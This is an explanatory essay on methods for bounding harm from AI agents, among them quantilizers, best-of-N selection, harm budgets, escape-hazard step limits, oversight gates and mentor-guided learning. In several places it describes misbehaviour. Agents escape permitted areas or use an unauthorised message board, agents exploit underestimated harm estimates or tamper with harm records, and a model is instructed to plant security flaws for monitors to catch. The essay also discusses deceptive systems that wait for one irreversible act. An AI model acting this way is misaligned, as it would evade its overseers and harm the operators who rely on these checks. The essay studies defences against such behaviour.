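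Another objection compares a quantilizer to a perfect maximiser that can send only a short message. Suppose the base distribution consists of random computer programs. A particular program of *n* bits turns up about once in 2^*n* tries, so a quantilizer needs a *q* of about 1/2^*n* to find it. A maximiser that can send about *n* bits can do just as well by sending that program. So anyone who distrusts a superintelligent maximiser limited to a short message should also distrust the quantilizer.

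The usual reply is that the base distribution determines how small *q* must be. Almost all random movements of a robot's joints are useless, so a quantilizer that starts from them needs a minute *q* to make coffee. If it starts instead from the actions of people operating the robot by joystick, who succeed half the time, *q* = 0.25 is small enough. That system is like a person with a very capable adviser who can send only two bits, enough to choose one of four ordinary attempts. The adviser could still choose the worst of the four, but it couldn't introduce a plan that no person would have thought of.

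MIRI makes a similar point about delegation. An AI that accepts any good enough plan might build a second AI that maximises the goal, since that would probably meet the standard. A quantilizer is unlikely to do this if people in its position rarely do. But as building AI agents becomes ordinary office work, a base distribution drawn from human behaviour may offer less protection against this.

### Best-of-*N* selection in 2026

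LessWrong's *Quantilization* calls the design more of a theoretical tool than something practical to build, and Forethought considers it an open problem how to train a quantilizer. But a closely related method, best-of-*N* selection, is already widely used for written answers. A language model writes *N* answers, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one.

Best-of-*N* has the same kind of guarantee as a quantilizer. It can return a given answer only if one of the *N* drafts is that answer, so the chance of returning it is at most *N* times its chance in a single draft. Best-of-100 can therefore raise a one-in-a-million chance to about one in 10,000, the same limit as for *q* = 0.01. The method suits text because rejected drafts have no effect on the world. An agent can't carry out 100 plans and keep the best, so it has to predict how each would turn out.

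Drawing more answers can make the result worse. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small Llama model answer school mathematics problems and used a reward model to choose among its answers. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 answers per problem. On harder reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. The larger pools contained more unusual answers that the reward model wrongly scored highly. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, had already constructed cases in which the loss from such errors grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of answers.

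Yu and colleagues reduce the problem by lowering the scores of unfamiliar answers. They train a second program to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers, then treat a large prediction error as a sign that an answer is unusual. With this penalty, accuracy on the mathematics problems peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% with 512 answers. On the harder tasks, accuracy still fell from 18.5% to 11.0%, although using the penalty without the reward model's score kept it at about 22%. Their proof that the method helps applies only to a simplified mathematical setting, and the penalty does not limit how bad an answer can be.

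In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) change how the program selects an answer. It draws *N* answers, keeps the best *N*/*M*, and returns one of those at random. With 10,000 answers and *M* = 100, it picks from the best 100. This is in effect a quantilizer with *q* = 1/*M*. No answer becomes more than *M* times as likely as in a single draw, however large *N* is, whereas the factor for best-of-*N* keeps growing with *N*.

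They measure success by win rate, which is how often the chosen answer is better than a random ordinary one. Mistakes by the reward model can reduce the win rate by up to roughly *M* times the share of ordinary pairs that it ranks wrongly. If that share is 0.1% and *M* is 100, the limit is around ten percentage points, and extra drafts don't increase it. With best-of-10,000, the limit would exceed 100%. Win rate is a poor measure of damage, however, because a catastrophic answer counts as one lost comparison, the same as a slightly dull one.

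Developers also train models to score well while penalising KL divergence from the original model. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) calculate the maximum rise in average score for a given divergence. In tests on summarising posts and answering harmful requests safely, best-of-*N* came close to this limit, while three common training methods, PPO, GRPO and DPO, fell well short. But getting close at high divergence took almost 10,000 drafts per question, which requires a lot of computation and could raise a one-in-a-million chance of disaster to about one in 100.

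Ideally, this kind of training multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(*r*/λ), where *r* is its score and λ is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If scores run from 0 to 1, no answer can become more than exp(1/λ) times as likely, which is about 148 times for λ = 0.2 and about 485 million times for λ = 0.05. A bounded score and a strong penalty would give a guarantee much like a quantilizer's. In practice, training only approximates this result, so a developer can't assume that the finished model respects the limit. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the loss from errors in the score can grow exponentially as the penalty weakens.

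These methods limit the average score, the average divergence or how much more likely an answer can become, but none of them gives a worst-case bound on damage. Any answer that was possible before can still appear on the first try. If the $1 million loss in the first example were a payment, using a prepaid card holding $1,000 would cap the loss at that amount and reduce the expected loss from at most $100 to at most ten cents.

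## Budgets for estimated harm

The budgets described so far take their charges from price lists or from weights a company sets in advance. In a more flexible design, a model predicts the harm of each action just before the action runs, and the gate uses that prediction as the charge.

With this design, a $20 refund to a regular customer can use less of the budget than a $2,000 refund to an account opened yesterday. But the budget limits damage only if the predictions of harm are high enough.

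### Pricing the risk of an action

Chen borrows from insurance and calls the charge a toll. The toll is the risk of the action minus the risk of the safe default that the gate can substitute for it. The safe default for paying an invoice is to draft the payment for approval, and the safe default for a financial trade is to simulate it. A contract fixes these defaults in advance so the operator can't pick one that makes the toll look small. If an action is less risky than its default, the toll is zero rather than negative, so an agent can't earn extra budget.

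Chen's main measure of risk gives large losses extra weight. For a loss *L*, it is:

risk = (1/γ) ln(average of exp(γ*L*))

A larger γ means more aversion to large losses. Suppose paying an invoice has a 1% chance of sending $10,000 to a fraudster, while only drafting the payment would lose nothing. The average loss from paying is $100, but with γ = 0.0005 the toll is 2,000 × ln(0.99 + 0.01 × e⁵), or about $1,812. A budget of $5,000 covers two such payments.

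As with any charge and gate, the budget is a hard cap on the total estimated toll, however bad the estimates are. By Chen's theorem, if there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that no estimate in the run is too low, then the total true toll also stays within the budget with probability at least 1 − δ.

The condition is demanding because it covers every estimate in the run. If each estimate has a 99.9% chance of being high enough, and the errors are independent, the chance that all of them are high enough over 1,000 actions is only 37%. If each estimate had at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of being too low, the chance that all of them are high enough would be at least 95%.

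Correct tolls cap risk, but the actual loss can still exceed the budget. If both invoices in the example turn out to be fraudulent, the company loses $20,000 on a budget of $5,000. The extra weight on large losses makes this unlikely. When each payment's loss is separate and the tolls are correct, the chance of losing *x* dollars or more is at most exp(−γ(*x* − *B*)), which is about 1 in 1,800 for $20,000. A $5,000 limit on the average loss would allow a chance of up to 1 in 4.

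### Estimates that are right on average

*CASEL* calculates the charge more simply, by multiplying the predicted chance that an action fails by the failure's severity on a scale from 0 to 1. An action with a 2% chance of failing and a severity of 0.5 has a charge of 0.01. For its bound on expected harm to hold, every charge must be at least the action's true average harm, given everything known when the gate decides.

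A well-calibrated estimate doesn't meet this condition. A forecaster is calibrated if 1% of the actions it gives a 1% chance of failing do fail. Half of those actions might have no chance of failing and the other half a 2% chance, so the charges for the risky half are half what they should be. The errors cancel if an agent takes both kinds equally often, but an agent that mostly takes the risky kind does up to twice the harm recorded in the ledger.

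The paper tested the method in a simulation, with 20 repetitions of 6,000 tasks and 20 actions in each task. Some tasks were harder than others, so the errors within a task tended to go in the same direction. The charge was too low for 54% of the actions that ran without a check. Many errors still cancelled, so average harm from these actions exceeded the budget by only 10% when the budget was 0.04 and by 2% when it was 0.08. But the ledger counted only these actions, and actions that went through a check and still failed caused about half of all the harm.

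Adding the ledger also made the system less safe. The simulated system could double-check an action, try it in a sandbox or ask a person to approve it. The last three methods below used the same amount of computing for these checks.

| Method | Tasks with serious harm | Tasks completed without error | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 32.76% | 29.48% | 0% |
| Check the actions most likely to fail | 14.75% | 48.79% | 6.9% |
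| *CASEL* without a ledger | 7.02% | 47.01% | 8.7% |
| *CASEL* with a ledger | 11.82% | 45.82% | 4.3% |

Once the budget ran out, the ledger sent even low-risk actions to be checked. This took up compute that the system would otherwise have used to check more dangerous actions.

This is good evidence against using a ledger to allocate a fixed amount of checking. It is weaker evidence against harm budgets in general, because this ledger never stopped a task. A gate that refused further actions would presumably have prevented more harm and finished fewer tasks. The simulation also used assumed success rates for its checks. Approval was assumed to remove 96% of failures, which is optimistic for a tired reviewer. The results also depended heavily on the severity estimates. Halving them raised the share of tasks with serious harm from 7.02% to 18.8%, even without the ledger.

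### Turning a tolerated risk into a step limit

Some harms are very hard to quantify. An owner may have no idea what an agent would do after breaking out of its permitted area, but may still have an estimate of how often it would break out. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) gives a formula that converts such an estimate into a limit on the number of steps the agent may take.

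At each step, a run can end because the agent finishes the job, stops safely, is shut down by a monitor, or escapes, meaning that one of its actions has an effect outside what the operator allowed. Otherwise the run continues. The escape hazard, *e*, is the chance of an escape at a given step if the run has lasted that long. The total hazard, *h*, is the chance that the run ends at that step for any of the four reasons. If both stay constant, the chance of an escape within *K* steps is:

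(*e*/*h*) × (1 − (1 − *h*)^*K*)

Setting this equal to the risk the owner will tolerate, ε, gives the largest acceptable number of steps:

*K* = ln(1 − ε*h*/*e*) / ln(1 − *h*), rounded down

With an escape hazard of 0.001, a total hazard of 0.01 and a tolerance of 5%, this is ln 0.5 / ln 0.99 = 68.97, so the limit is 68 steps. The chance of an escape is 4.95% after 68 steps and just over 5% after 69. An owner who accepts a 10% chance of escape needs no limit, because only one run in ten ends in an escape even without one.

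The total hazard matters because an agent that finishes or gives up quickly has less time to escape. If the agent never finished or gave up, the total hazard would be 0.001 and the limit would fall to 51 steps. An owner who trusts only the estimate of the escape hazard can use this lower limit.

Better containment can greatly raise the limit. The escape hazard is the chance that the agent tries something outside its permitted area multiplied by the chance that the attempt works. If stronger barriers halved the chance that an attempt works, and nothing else changed, the limit would rise from 68 steps to 313.

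The formula assumes that an escape is as likely at the 68th step as at the first, and that the hazards don't depend on the step limit, so Bouke describes the result as "not a guarantee". An agent that has failed at the same task sixty times may well be more likely to look for a way around the rules. In the OpenAI incident mentioned earlier, the agents shared information on a message board they had no permission to create. Bouke calculates that a task no model had solved was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as one that some model had solved. An escape hazard measured on ordinary tasks could therefore greatly underestimate the hazard on an impossible one.

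Good measurements are also scarce. Bouke reviewed 102 safety evaluations of agents and found none that published everything needed to estimate the hazards. If the true escape hazard in the example were 0.002 and the other hazards stayed the same, the chance of an escape within 68 steps would be 9.6%.

The 68-step limit also holds for only one agent. If 100 independent agents each ran for up to 68 steps, the chance of at least one escape would be over 99%. Even if each agent ran for only one step, the chance would be 9.5%, which is more than the owner will accept.

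### Allowing for several theories

A single estimate of harm can be far off if the model behind it is wrong. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes keeping many theories of the world, each weighted by how well it has predicted the data so far. The gate then evaluates an action using the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible.

Suppose there are three theories:

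| Theory | Weight | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9% | 2% |
| C | 1% | 40% |

The weighted average is 0.67%, which would be far too low if C were true. The proposed method ranks the theories by weight. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. With α = 0.05, it keeps A and B, and the estimate is 2%. With α = 0.005, it also keeps C, and the estimate rises to 40%.

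Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm never exceeds this estimate at any point in the run, provided α is less than δ times the true theory's starting weight. The true theory must therefore be on the list, and the designer needs some idea of its starting weight. If that weight was one in a thousand and the designer wants 99% confidence, α has to be below 0.00001. With α that low, a great many pessimistic theories remain under consideration. Bengio and colleagues say that these are "not hard bounds".

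They tested the method on a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten options to earn high rewards, but a reward above a certain level causes an explosion that ends the game. With a very small α, the gate rejected almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, the gate rarely intervened and the agent often died. Intermediate values did about as well as using the weighted average, though sometimes with more deaths and less reward. Even in a game this small, getting the theoretical guarantee meant giving up a lot of reward.

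The gate in the game also judged each action separately and kept no ledger of total risk. By the paper's calculation, 25 actions with a 10% chance of harm each give a 93% chance of dying. A ledger could fix this by adding up the pessimistic estimates for each action and capping the total. With a cap of 5%, the chance of any harm in the whole run would be at most 5% plus δ. On the figures above, though, a single action judged by theory C would use eight times that budget.

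The paper leaves open how to do these calculations for realistic theories, and how to correct for errors when a neural network approximates them. Chen's runtime has the same problem, because its theorem assumes the estimates are high enough but does not show how to produce them.

### Adjusting the gate after mistakes

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) propose an approach that doesn't require a correct theory. It starts with a rough measure of danger and makes the system more cautious whenever it does harm.

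At each step, the agent proposes several actions and gives each a score for usefulness. One of them is a harmless default. A panel of weaker models, the overseers, also scores every action. The penalty for an action is the total difference between the overseers' scores for it and their scores for the default. The system chooses the action with the highest value of:

usefulness − λ × penalty

After each action, the system receives a score from 0 to 1 for the harm it did and changes its level of caution, λ, by η × (harm − α), where α is the target rate of harm and η sets how fast λ changes. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a fully harmful action raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005.

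If some level of caution, λ*, is enough to rule out harmful actions, and λ starts at zero, then total harm over *T* actions is at most:

α*T* + λ*/η + 1

This holds in every run, even if an adversary chooses the situations. But the first term grows for as long as the agent works, so the method limits the rate of harm but not the total.

The guarantee still holds if the overseers' mistakes are small enough. Suppose a harmful action is never more than 1 point more useful than the default, and accurate overseers would give every harmful action a penalty of at least 2, so λ* is 1/2. If the overseers' errors on any one action can total up to 0.8, the penalty could shrink by twice that amount, because the overseers may misjudge both the action and the default. The smallest penalty is then 0.4, and λ* rises to 2.5. With η = 0.1 and a 5% target, the limit on harm over 1,000 actions rises from 56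 to 76. If the errors can reach 1, the penalty could fall to zero and the guarantee fails.

By the same formula, a target of zero would cap total harm at 6 units with accurate overseers and 26 with the less accurate ones, however long the agent runs. The level of caution could then only go up, so the agent might end up taking the default every time. One unit of harm is the worst outcome of a single action, as defined by the designer, so it could be a catastrophe. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method isn't well suited to very rare disasters.

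The researchers tested it on 300 real software problems. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions to each, and in about half the cases they secretly told it to plant a security flaw in the most thorough one. The default was a minimal solution, which never had a planted flaw. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed each solution, but each copy saw only four other files from the project.

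| Setting | Planted flaws accepted | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the minimal solution | 0 | 36 |
| Target of 5% | 15 | 43 |
| Target of 25% | 63 | 59 |
| No oversight | 165 | 87 |

The system stayed close to its targets, which is impressive given how little the reviewers could see. Most companies would still prefer the minimal solutions, because the system, with a 5% target, solved only seven more problems and accepted 15 planted flaws.

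In a text adventure game with labelled ethical violations, caution reduced the reward much less. A 10% target cut the violation rate from 21.5% to 10.9%, while the average reward fell only from 54 to 49. Always taking the least harmful action reduced the average reward to 35.

In the coding experiment, the system learned immediately after each choice whether the solution contained a flaw, because the researchers had planted the flaws themselves. In real use, a company might not discover such a flaw for years. The paper shows that a feedback delay of up to *D* actions adds at most *D* units to the limit on total harm. But if the feedback consistently misses some of the harm, the actual rate of harm can stay above the target indefinitely.

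### Letting the agent see its budget

In *CASEL*, the budget often ran out before the agent finished the task. An agent that can observe its remaining budget could save some for later. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to reinforcement learning by adding the remaining safety budget to the agent's observations. During training, the agent receives a heavy penalty whenever the budget falls below zero. It can then learn to take a risky shortcut when it has plenty of budget and a slower route when it has little.

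The method guarantees that harm stays within the budget "almost surely", which in mathematics means with probability one. The proof assumes an infinite penalty for overspending, so any positive chance of overspending would make a policy's average cost infinite. If some policy has a finite average cost, the best policy must too, so its probability of overspending is zero.

That result applies to the perfect policy, which training may not find. A computer can't use an infinite penalty either. With a penalty of 200, a shortcut that earns one extra point and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding the budget is worth taking, because the average penalty is 0.2. The proof also requires that some policy can always stay within the budget and that harm is measured correctly at every step.

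In the experiments, raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs that went over budget, but raising it to 10,000 or more led to more violations, probably because such large penalties disrupted the training. On a simple task of swinging up a pendulum, all 500 test runs for each method stayed within budget, which is still compatible with a true violation rate of about 0.6%. On a harder task, in which a simulated robot had to reach a goal while avoiding unsafe areas, a few runs went over budget.

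In a task with a double pendulum, a program that couldn't see its budget became too cautious, left part of the budget unused and did worse than one that could see it. The researchers also trained one program on many budgets, so an owner could choose the budget afterwards without retraining it.

The method doesn't prevent violations during training, so the program has to be trained where its mistakes are harmless. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) reports that changing the starting budget on a schedule during training can reduce these violations.

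*On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models. As the model writes, the software subtracts the estimated harm of the text so far from a budget and steers the search for the next words away from continuations likely to exceed it. The researchers prove that the method is almost surely safe, meaning safe with probability one. In tests, 100% of the answers were safe with Beaver-7B-v3, but only 91.04% with Alpaca-7B. The proof describes an ideal version of the software, so it does not rule out such failures in practice.

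An ordinary gate could enforce the budget where training falls short. The program would plan around its remaining budget, and the gate would block any action that exceeded it. A hostile agent would benefit from seeing the budget too, since it would know how much harm it could do before the gate stopped it.

### Actions whose harm the estimate underrates

All these methods are weakest against an agent that looks for mistakes in the estimates. Suppose every action does one unit of harm, and the estimator gives the correct figure for 999 of every 1,000 actions but 0.01 units for the other. With a budget of 100 units, an agent that chooses at random can take about 100 actions. An agent that finds the underestimated action and repeats it can take 10,000, doing 10,000 units of harm while the estimated total is only 100.

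An agent can learn to exploit errors in the harm estimates without being malicious, because training that rewards it for finishing jobs within a budget also rewards it for finding actions whose harm is underestimated. Ordinary tests of the estimator may not reveal the problem, because they usually rely on the assumption that future actions will resemble past ones. Chen notes that this assumption generally fails when an agent's choices depend on the estimates, and suggests calibration methods that keep updating while the agent works, though these can correct an estimate only after somebody has noticed the harm.

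*CASEL* offers a partial remedy. It also tests a fixed threshold below which actions may run without a check. A threshold that is safe for all low-scoring actions may not be safe for the ones an agent actually picks, so the paper measures the harm from the actions that the complete system ran without a check. In its simulation, the true average harm never exceeded the chosen limit. Certifying a threshold took 40,000 separate tasks for each repetition, and the result applies only to the agent tested. If that agent later learns to choose differently, the owner has to test it again.

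Using several theories makes a loophole harder to find, because an action has to look safe under every plausible theory. An agent might still learn the weaknesses of the program that approximates those theories, and Bengio and colleagues list preventing this as an open problem. They also suggest a defence against an agent that tampers with the records of harm. One theory might predict whether harm occurs and another whether anyone records it. The two fit the data equally well until the first successful tampering, so a sufficiently cautious gate keeps both. If the first theory counts tampering itself as harm, the gate can reject the first attempt.

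In Overman and Bayati's system, an action is penalized for looking unusually good as well as unusually bad. An agent that flatters the overseers therefore gains nothing by making a harmful action look safer than the default. Its best strategy is to make the harmful action look exactly like the default, and the proof rules this out only by assuming that the overseers can always tell the two apart.

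A minimum deduction for every action needs no such assumption. If every action in the earlier example deducted at least 0.5 from the budget, the agent could repeat the action whose harm was underestimated only 200 times, and total harm could not exceed 200 units. The minimum would also apply to harmless actions, so an agent that needed to read 300 files to do its job would run out of budget after 200.

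## Learning when mistakes cannot be undone

When harm is hard to estimate in advance, an AI system can still learn from its mistakes if people can tolerate them. In *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the system's decisions. Then only its average behaviour over a long period matters, and developers can keep retraining the system before anything irreversible happens.

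If each mistake causes a loss of at most *d*, and training corrects the system after at most *m* mistakes, the total loss is at most *m* × *d*. For example, a shop's agent might decide 500 refund requests a day and pay at most $20 on each. Every night, staff check its decisions and retrain it on the correct answers. If a new kind of fraud fools the agent, it could get all 500 requests wrong before the retraining, and the shop would lose at most 500 × $20 = $10,000.

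### How many mistakes a learner makes

Some learners have a proven limit on *m*. Suppose there are 1,024 possible rules for refunds, one of which is always right, and the learner follows the majority of the rules that have made no mistakes so far. Whenever the majority is wrong, the learner can discard at least half of the remaining rules, so it makes at most ten mistakes. If it learns the correct answers only at night, it can repeat a mistake all day, but it makes mistakes on at most ten days. The shop's total loss is then at most $100,000, however long the agent runs. This bound holds only if the right rule is on the list and the staff find the mistakes.

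In 1988 the computer scientist Nick Littlestone extended this reasoning to infinite sets of rules. The Littlestone dimension of a set is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best possible learner, and it is infinite for some simple sets. *No-Regret Language Generation* (2026) proves a similar result for programs that learn to generate text from demonstrations. A generator can keep its total mistakes below a fixed limit for some collections of languages, but for others every generator's worst-case total is infinite, so there is no finite *m* to multiply by *d*.

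Little of this theory applies to neural networks. Christiano aims for a total loss on the order of ρ*k*√*T*, where ρ is the largest loss one decision can cause, *k* is the number of decisions before retraining takes effect, and *T* is the total number of decisions. For the shop, ignoring constant factors, that is $10,000 × √*T*. The limit is $10 million after a million decisions, or $10 a decision, and $100 million after 100 million decisions, or $1 a decision. As with his reputation protocol, the average loss per decision falls, but the total has no cap. For the first 250,000 decisions, this limit is more than the agent could lose by getting every refund wrong.

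Christiano acknowledges that the usual proof of such a limit covers only simpler learning problems, but expects neural networks to behave similarly.

### When the low-stakes argument fails

The argument assumes that *d* is small, that somebody notices the mistakes, and that correction is faster than the harm.

An irreversible act can make *d* very large. If the refund agent can also delete the customer database, a single mistake that deletes it could cost $5 million. Retraining the agent that night would not bring the data back. Christiano's definition covers this because ρ includes a decision's later consequences, even if the system behaves perfectly afterwards. An agent that can delete the database is therefore not in a low-stakes situation.

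Mistakes that nobody notices don't count towards *m*, because they never lead to a correction. If staff check a fraudulent refund and approve it, they train the agent to pay more like it. Christiano warns that even if every big change takes thousands of small steps, things could deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces" that people don't understand. Small stakes give people time, but they still need to be able to tell good decisions from bad ones.

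Correction can also be too slow. If the shop's owner runs 100 copies of the agent and still retrains them only at night, the possible loss before a correction rises from $10,000 to $1 million.

A more serious objection is that a system might behave well until one bad act is enough to achieve its aims. It might make no mistakes for years, so its developers would have nothing to correct. Developers cannot tell from the number of past mistakes how much damage the next one will do.

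The reply is that in a truly low-stakes situation, the moment the system is waiting for never comes. Christiano's definition requires that the AI systems in the world can't quickly corrupt their own training or seize control of resources. This assumption is about what the systems can do, so it doesn't depend on their motives. But somebody has to keep it true, and after two years of perfect refunds, the owner may well raise the agent's limit from $20 to $20,000. One day's decisions could then cost $10 million.

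Christiano divides alignment roughly into the low-stakes problem and the problem of handling catastrophes. He starts with the former because he can define it precisely, not because he thinks the real world is low-stakes. A later commenter on the essay thinks existing techniques have mostly solved the low-stakes problem, leaving abrupt, irreversible acts by deceptive systems as the main danger. That view seems too optimistic for work whose quality people can't yet judge, but it explains why the rest of this research concentrates on irreversible mistakes.

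### Staying close to a safe default

One way to limit losses during learning is to compare the learner's results with those of an option already known to be acceptable. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a company that wants to try new versions of its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses one of several options and sees only the reward from the one it chose. Standard methods try every option early on, including the bad ones.

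The conservative rule requires that after every round *t*, the learner's total reward be at least (1 − α) times what the default would have earned. With α = 0.1 and a default page that earns an average of 50 cents a visitor, the learner must have averaged at least 45 cents a visitor so far. Each visitor who sees the default therefore adds an average of 5 cents to a budget for trying other pages, and each visitor who sees a page that earns nothing uses up 45 cents. The learner has to show the default to nine visitors before it can show the tenth a page that might earn nothing.

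The paper's method, Conservative UCB, picks the option that could plausibly be the best. It then cautiously estimates the budget that would remain after trying that option. If the estimate is negative, it uses the default instead. Like an agent that can see its remaining harm budget, it takes more risks when it has more budget left.

Caution adds to the learner's regret, which is how much less reward it earns than if it had always chosen the best option. With *K* alternatives and *n* rounds, regret without the conservative rule is on the order of √(*nKL*), where *L* grows only slowly with *n*. The rule adds regret on the order of *KL*/(αμ₀), where μ₀ is the default's average reward.

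For instance, if *K* is 4, *L* is 20 and there are a million visitors, ordinary regret is roughly $8,900 and the conservative rule adds about $1,600, again ignoring constant factors. Reducing the permitted loss from 10% to 1% would raise that addition to $16,000. A simpler plan is to use the default until the budget can cover all possible losses from learning, but this could multiply the ordinary regret by about 20. Wu and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better than theirs in the worst case.

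If an adversary chooses the rewards, the extra reward that Wu and colleagues' method gives up is on the order of *KL*²/(αμ₀)². The factor that depends on the default and the permitted loss rises from 20 to 400 in the website example. They don't know whether a better method could avoid this increase.

The rule limits only the rate of loss, so the company could be $50,000 behind the default after a million visitors and $50 million behind after a billion. The learner can also save up its budget. If it shows the default to 10,000 visitors, it builds up $500, enough to show a worthless page to the next 1,111. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a stricter rule that prevents saving up by requiring every choice to have an expected reward of at least (1 − α) times the default's.

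Conservative UCB keeps the expected reward of its choices above the limit with high probability, but chance can still push the actual reward below it. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the limit to the actual reward in each run. For more general learning problems, *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that allowing for chance would require loosening the limit by an amount that grows with the square root of time.

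These methods also need a limit on how bad one round can be. On the website, the worst outcome is a visitor who earns the company nothing. A page that leaked every customer's password could do far more damage than the whole budget allows, and the learner would discover this only by trying the page.

### Asking before acting

A learner can't always discover safely whether an action is safe. Suppose it has two buttons, one of which leads to a high reward and the other to a low reward, in both cases forever. With no other information, it can only guess which to press. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) let the learner ask a mentor, such as a doctor who supervises an AI surgeon.

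Plaut and colleagues study a learner that, at each step, sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor to show it what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, and the product of these probabilities is the chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run. The learner never sees the probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers. Its regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own. Plaut and colleagues want regret to approach zero as the planned number of steps grows, while the share of steps on which the learner asks for help also approaches zero.

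They first prove that this is impossible in general, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. Suppose a learner faces a million situations, each described by a number between 0 and 1, and an adversary divides that range into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe, and the other has, on average, a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The safe action varies at random from section to section, so an answer about one section reveals nothing about the others.

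If the learner asks 1,000 questions, it knows nothing about at least 9,000 sections. It guesses wrong in about 450,000 situations, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000. Asking about every section would take 10,000 questions, but in a longer run the adversary can use more sections. If the share of situations in which a learner asks a question falls to zero, it will eventually face a case it can't handle.

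### Using answers from similar situations

Plaut and colleagues need two assumptions to get a positive result. The first is that the mentor's policy belongs to a set the learner could learn if mistakes were harmless, such as one with finite Littlestone dimension. The second, local generalization, is that advice for one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If two situations are a distance *x* apart, applying the mentor's answer from one to the other adds at most *L* × *x* to the risk, where *L* is now a fixed number that describes how quickly advice becomes unreliable with distance.

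For example, a doctor's advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray probably also applies to a 3.1 mm spot. If *L* is 0.01 per millimetre, using the same advice for the larger spot adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the risk. If the risk jumps at exactly 3 mm, the two spots are not similar, and the measure of distance has to place them further apart.

The learner then works as follows:

1. It predicts what the mentor would do, based on earlier answers.
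2. It finds the most similar situation in which it asked for help and the mentor chose that action.
3. If the distance is at most ε, it takes the action. Otherwise, it asks.

It also asks at random from time to time, so that it keeps learning.

The proof uses a version of the *m* × *d* bound. The learner makes a limited number of wrong predictions, and each one adds at most *L* × ε to the risk because the learner acts only in familiar situations. With *L* at 0.01 per millimetre and ε at 0.1 mm, 20 wrong predictions add at most 2 percentage points. The learner keeps *d* small by asking for help in unfamiliar situations, so the proof doesn't depend on the world being low-stakes.

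A smaller ε reduces the risk but requires more questions. Halving ε roughly doubles the number of questions needed to cover all the possibilities if one number describes each situation, but multiplies it by about 1,000 if ten numbers do.

### Actions that change what comes next

In the first paper, the learner only has to avoid catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), a sequel published in a journal in 2026, also requires the learner to earn a high reward when its actions determine which situations it meets later. The paper compares the learner's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. Some earlier researchers judged a learner only by whether it did as well as possible from wherever it had ended up, so a learner that had made an irreversible mistake could count as a success.

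The sequel proves that a learner that can reliably avoid catastrophe also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. If its extra risk totals at most 0.1% over 10,000 steps, and each step earns at most one unit, its expected reward is at most about ten units below the mentor's. Earlier guarantees of this kind depended on a finite number of possible situations, which let the learner eventually ask about all of them.

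By the sequel's formula, the number of questions grows in proportion to *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)), where *T* is the number of steps and *n* is how many numbers describe a situation. The table ignores constant factors.

| Numbers describing a situation | Share of steps with a question, 1 million steps | Share of steps with a question, 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 10% | 3.2% |
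| 10 | 53% | 39% |
| 100 | 93% | 90% |

An AI surgeon would need far more than ten numbers to describe an operation, so the mentor would have to answer nearly all the time. The limit on extra risk also shrinks very slowly. With ten numbers and a million steps, its main factor is still 0.53, so the theorem doesn't rule out a very high chance of catastrophe.

Plaut and colleagues say that the method isn't ready for practical use. It requires a perfect measure of how similar two situations are, and reliably recognising unfamiliar situations is still a major open problem. Starting with a set of recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of questions the learner asks its mentor. Even then, the learner would be only about as safe as the mentor. If the mentor has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe over the run, a learner with no regret can have the same chance. Under several assumptions,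 the guarantee limits the probability of a catastrophe, but it doesn't limit how much harm one could do.

### Learning without a mentor

A mentor may not be available. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, replace the mentor with the option of doing nothing, which always earns zero. The learner already has a policy that works in familiar situations and must decide when to use it. Acting can earn at most one unit, but there is no limit on how much it can lose.

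The learner acts only within a trusted distance of the most familiar situation. Suppose the policy's average reward is positive in that situation and falls by at most 0.1 for each unit of distance. Acting once at a distance of 20 or less then loses at most 2 units on average, which the learner can tolerate. The learner divides the trusted region into small cells and keeps acting in each one until it has evidence that acting there does harm. Outside the region, it always does nothing.

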